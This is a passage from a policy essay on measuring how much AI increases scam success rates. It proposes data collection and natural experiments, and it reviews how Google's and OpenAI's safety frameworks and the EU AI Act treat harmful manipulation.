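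Gallup's survey gives a rough value of 12% for *s*. Nobody has a comparable figure for *a*. To help estimate it, email providers, phone companies and social media platforms could keep random samples of confirmed scam attempts, including failed ones. AI companies could then search their own logs for the same text, although this would miss scammers who run open models on their own computers.

Banks and police could also record the use of AI in scams in the same way. A useful form would ask several questions about it, because a single "AI involved" box combines too many different things.

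| Question | What the answer would separate |
|---|---|
| Did the scam advertise an AI product? | Fake "AI trading bots" from scams that used AI |
| Did a voice or video imitate a real person? | Impersonation from other uses of AI |
| Did AI write messages or hold conversations? | Help with text from help with voices and video |
| How does anyone know? | A victim's guess from seized chat logs or technical evidence |

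Each question should allow the answer "unknown".

Investigators could then check a sample of cases in detail to find out how often victims are wrong. Suppose victims notice AI in 30% of the scams that used it and wrongly report it in 5% of those that didn't. If 12% of victims report AI, the share of scams that actually used it is (0.12 − 0.05) / (0.30 − 0.05), or 28%. Without such a check, reports could rise just because people had become better at noticing AI.

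Most organisations see only part of a scam. A messaging platform can see whom a scammer contacted and who replied, a bank sees who paid, and an AI company may see how the scammer wrote the messages. Linking these records would show what share of contacted people paid, with and without AI. Companies already share leads about individual scam networks, as WhatsApp did with OpenAI. Routinely linking records would expose far more private data, so an independent body might have to match them and release only totals.

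Such data could easily be large enough. Americans each notice at least 130 scam calls a year, or roughly 95 million a day in total. Detecting a doubling of the success rate from one victim per 15,000 calls would take about 706,000 calls, less than 1% of the daily total.

Scammers who use AI differ from those who don't, and a larger sample wouldn't fix that. Natural experiments, in which some outside event changes who can use AI, would help. Suppose a new voice model works in Polish but not Czech for its first six months, and in that time payments per 10,000 scam calls rise from 6 to 9 in Polish and from 5 to 6 in Czech. The Czech rise of 1 is an estimate of how much the Polish rate would have risen without the model, so the model's estimated effect is 2 extra payments per 10,000 calls. The estimate is wrong if something else changed in only one country, such as a bank's security checks. It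 also requires a count of scam calls in each language.

A new bank rule can provide similar evidence about defences if it starts at different times for different firms. If a random half of UK firms had begun following the refund rules a year later than the rest, the rules' effect on losses would be much clearer.

### What AI developers measure

Among AI developers, Google has published the tests that come closest to measuring how well manipulation works. Google DeepMind (2025) added harmful manipulation to the risks for which it sets a "critical capability level", a point at which a model could cause severe harm without extra safeguards. A Google representative told Axios that year that the company had built a new set of tests for this risk. Akbulut and colleagues' experiments use the same approach. Google's model card for Gemini 3 Pro, a document about the model, included early results.

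The current version of Google's *Frontier Safety Framework*, from April 2026, includes a threshold for manipulation. A model reaches it if it can "systematically and substantially change beliefs and behavior" in high-stakes situations and this would probably add harm on a severe scale. Google calls the threshold exploratory and says it may change a great deal. The definition gives no success rate or number of victims, so an outsider couldn't tell from an experiment's results whether a model had crossed it. The newsletter frontierrisk argues in *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1* that the framework still depends on Google's own judgment, with little outside accountability.

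Google measures added harm against a world without generative AI, which is a sensible baseline for scams. Current crime figures can't provide that baseline, but the template and unaided human groups in an experiment would.

By contrast, OpenAI removed persuasion from the risks covered by its Preparedness Framework in April 2025. OpenAI tracks a risk under the framework only if the harm is plausible, measurable, severe, "net new", and either immediate or impossible to remedy. "Severe" means thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. OpenAI says persuasion doesn't meet the criteria but doesn't explain which ones it fails. It also says many of persuasion's risks need solutions from society as a whole. It now relies on usage rules, such as a ban on political campaigning, and on investigations of misuse. Some critics objected to the removal (Fortune, 2025).

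For scams, the size criterion is probably the hardest to meet. Gallup estimates that Americans lose about 68 billion dollars a year to scams, so even if AI doubled those losses, the increase would be well short of hundreds of billions. It is less clear whether scams meet the "net new" criterion. Criminals already run every kind of scam in question, but OpenAI also counts an outcome as new if AI makes it possible at a new scale or a much lower cost.

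Removing persuasion was consistent with a framework meant for catastrophes. The argument about society is weaker as a reason not to measure persuasion, because banks and governments can't prepare for more persuasive scams without knowing how persuasive models are. OpenAI promises to publish test results only for the risks it tracks, so the framework doesn't commit it to reporting on persuasion when it releases a model. The framework now covers social engineering only as part of studying whether models could carry out long attacks on their own, "including successful social engineering attacks when needed", and OpenAI doesn't yet track this ability as closely as its main risks.

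OpenAI returned manipulation to its risk categories in May 2026 in its *Frontier Governance Framework*, a separate document written to meet legal requirements. The framework sets out three levels of risk for hacking, for weapons such as biological ones, and for loss of control over AI, but none for harmful manipulation. It describes the company's approach to manipulation as exploratory and says that monitoring after release may work better than testing before it. Its examples of manipulation are influence operations and election interference, not fraud.

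When AI companies monitor their systems for scams, they observe actual criminals and don't need to deceive volunteers. But they can find only the misuse they recognise, and most moderation tools don't flag romance-baiting chats, which look innocent. Monitoring also can't provide a success rate unless someone finds out whether the targets sent money.

The document's idea of severe harm also fits scams poorly. It includes losses of more than $1 billion from a single incident. If AI raised the share of Americans who lose money to scams each year by 0.1 percentage points, about 267,000 more people would lose money. At the average loss in Gallup's survey, they would lose about $1.2 billion in total, but those losses would come from thousands of separate crimes and so wouldn't count as a single incident. The theft of $6.3 billion from Binance in October 2026 was a single incident of that size,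 but it would count only if a model had materially contributed to it.

OpenAI's rules may change again, though for a reason unrelated to persuasion. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reported in August that the company was rewriting the Preparedness Framework because its Astra model had come close to the critical threshold for hacking.

### What European law requires

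The European Union's AI Act bans some manipulative uses of AI. *Recital 29*, which explains the ban, covers techniques that people don't notice and ones they notice but "can still be deceived" by. The phone experiment seems to be an example of the second kind, since many volunteers said they had recognised the AI and gave it the information anyway.

The EU AI Act's ban on manipulative AI applies only if the manipulation causes or is likely to cause significant harm. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act* calls this a high bar with some very subjective parts, though the manipulation need not be intentional. Scammers are already breaking the law, so the ban probably matters more to legitimate businesses, such as a company whose sales chatbot learns to pressure lonely customers. An experiment that measured how many people a chatbot misled, and how much they lost as a result,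 would provide direct evidence of whether harm was likely.

Developers of the most advanced models have further duties, and a voluntary code of practice gives them one way to comply. According to CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, the code requires them to assess four risks in every case, including harmful manipulation. The European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter* of the code requires them to complete a full assessment before putting a model on the market and to keep monitoring it afterwards.

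This is hard to reconcile with OpenAI's preference for monitoring, since the company presents its governance framework as its public summary for the code. The code seems to allow some risks to have no defined levels, so the lack of levels for manipulation may not breach it. But the code still calls for a developer to analyse each risk and decide whether it is acceptable before release, which is hard without measuring how many people the model can deceive.

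The code also leaves out many of the models that scammers could use. The experts who led its drafting assumed that only about 5 to 15 companies would have these duties. The law presumes that a model is covered if its training took more than 10²⁵ calculations, far more than small models need. The small open models that wrote the TU Braunschweig emails for three cents each would probably fall below that threshold, so their developers wouldn't have to test them for manipulation.
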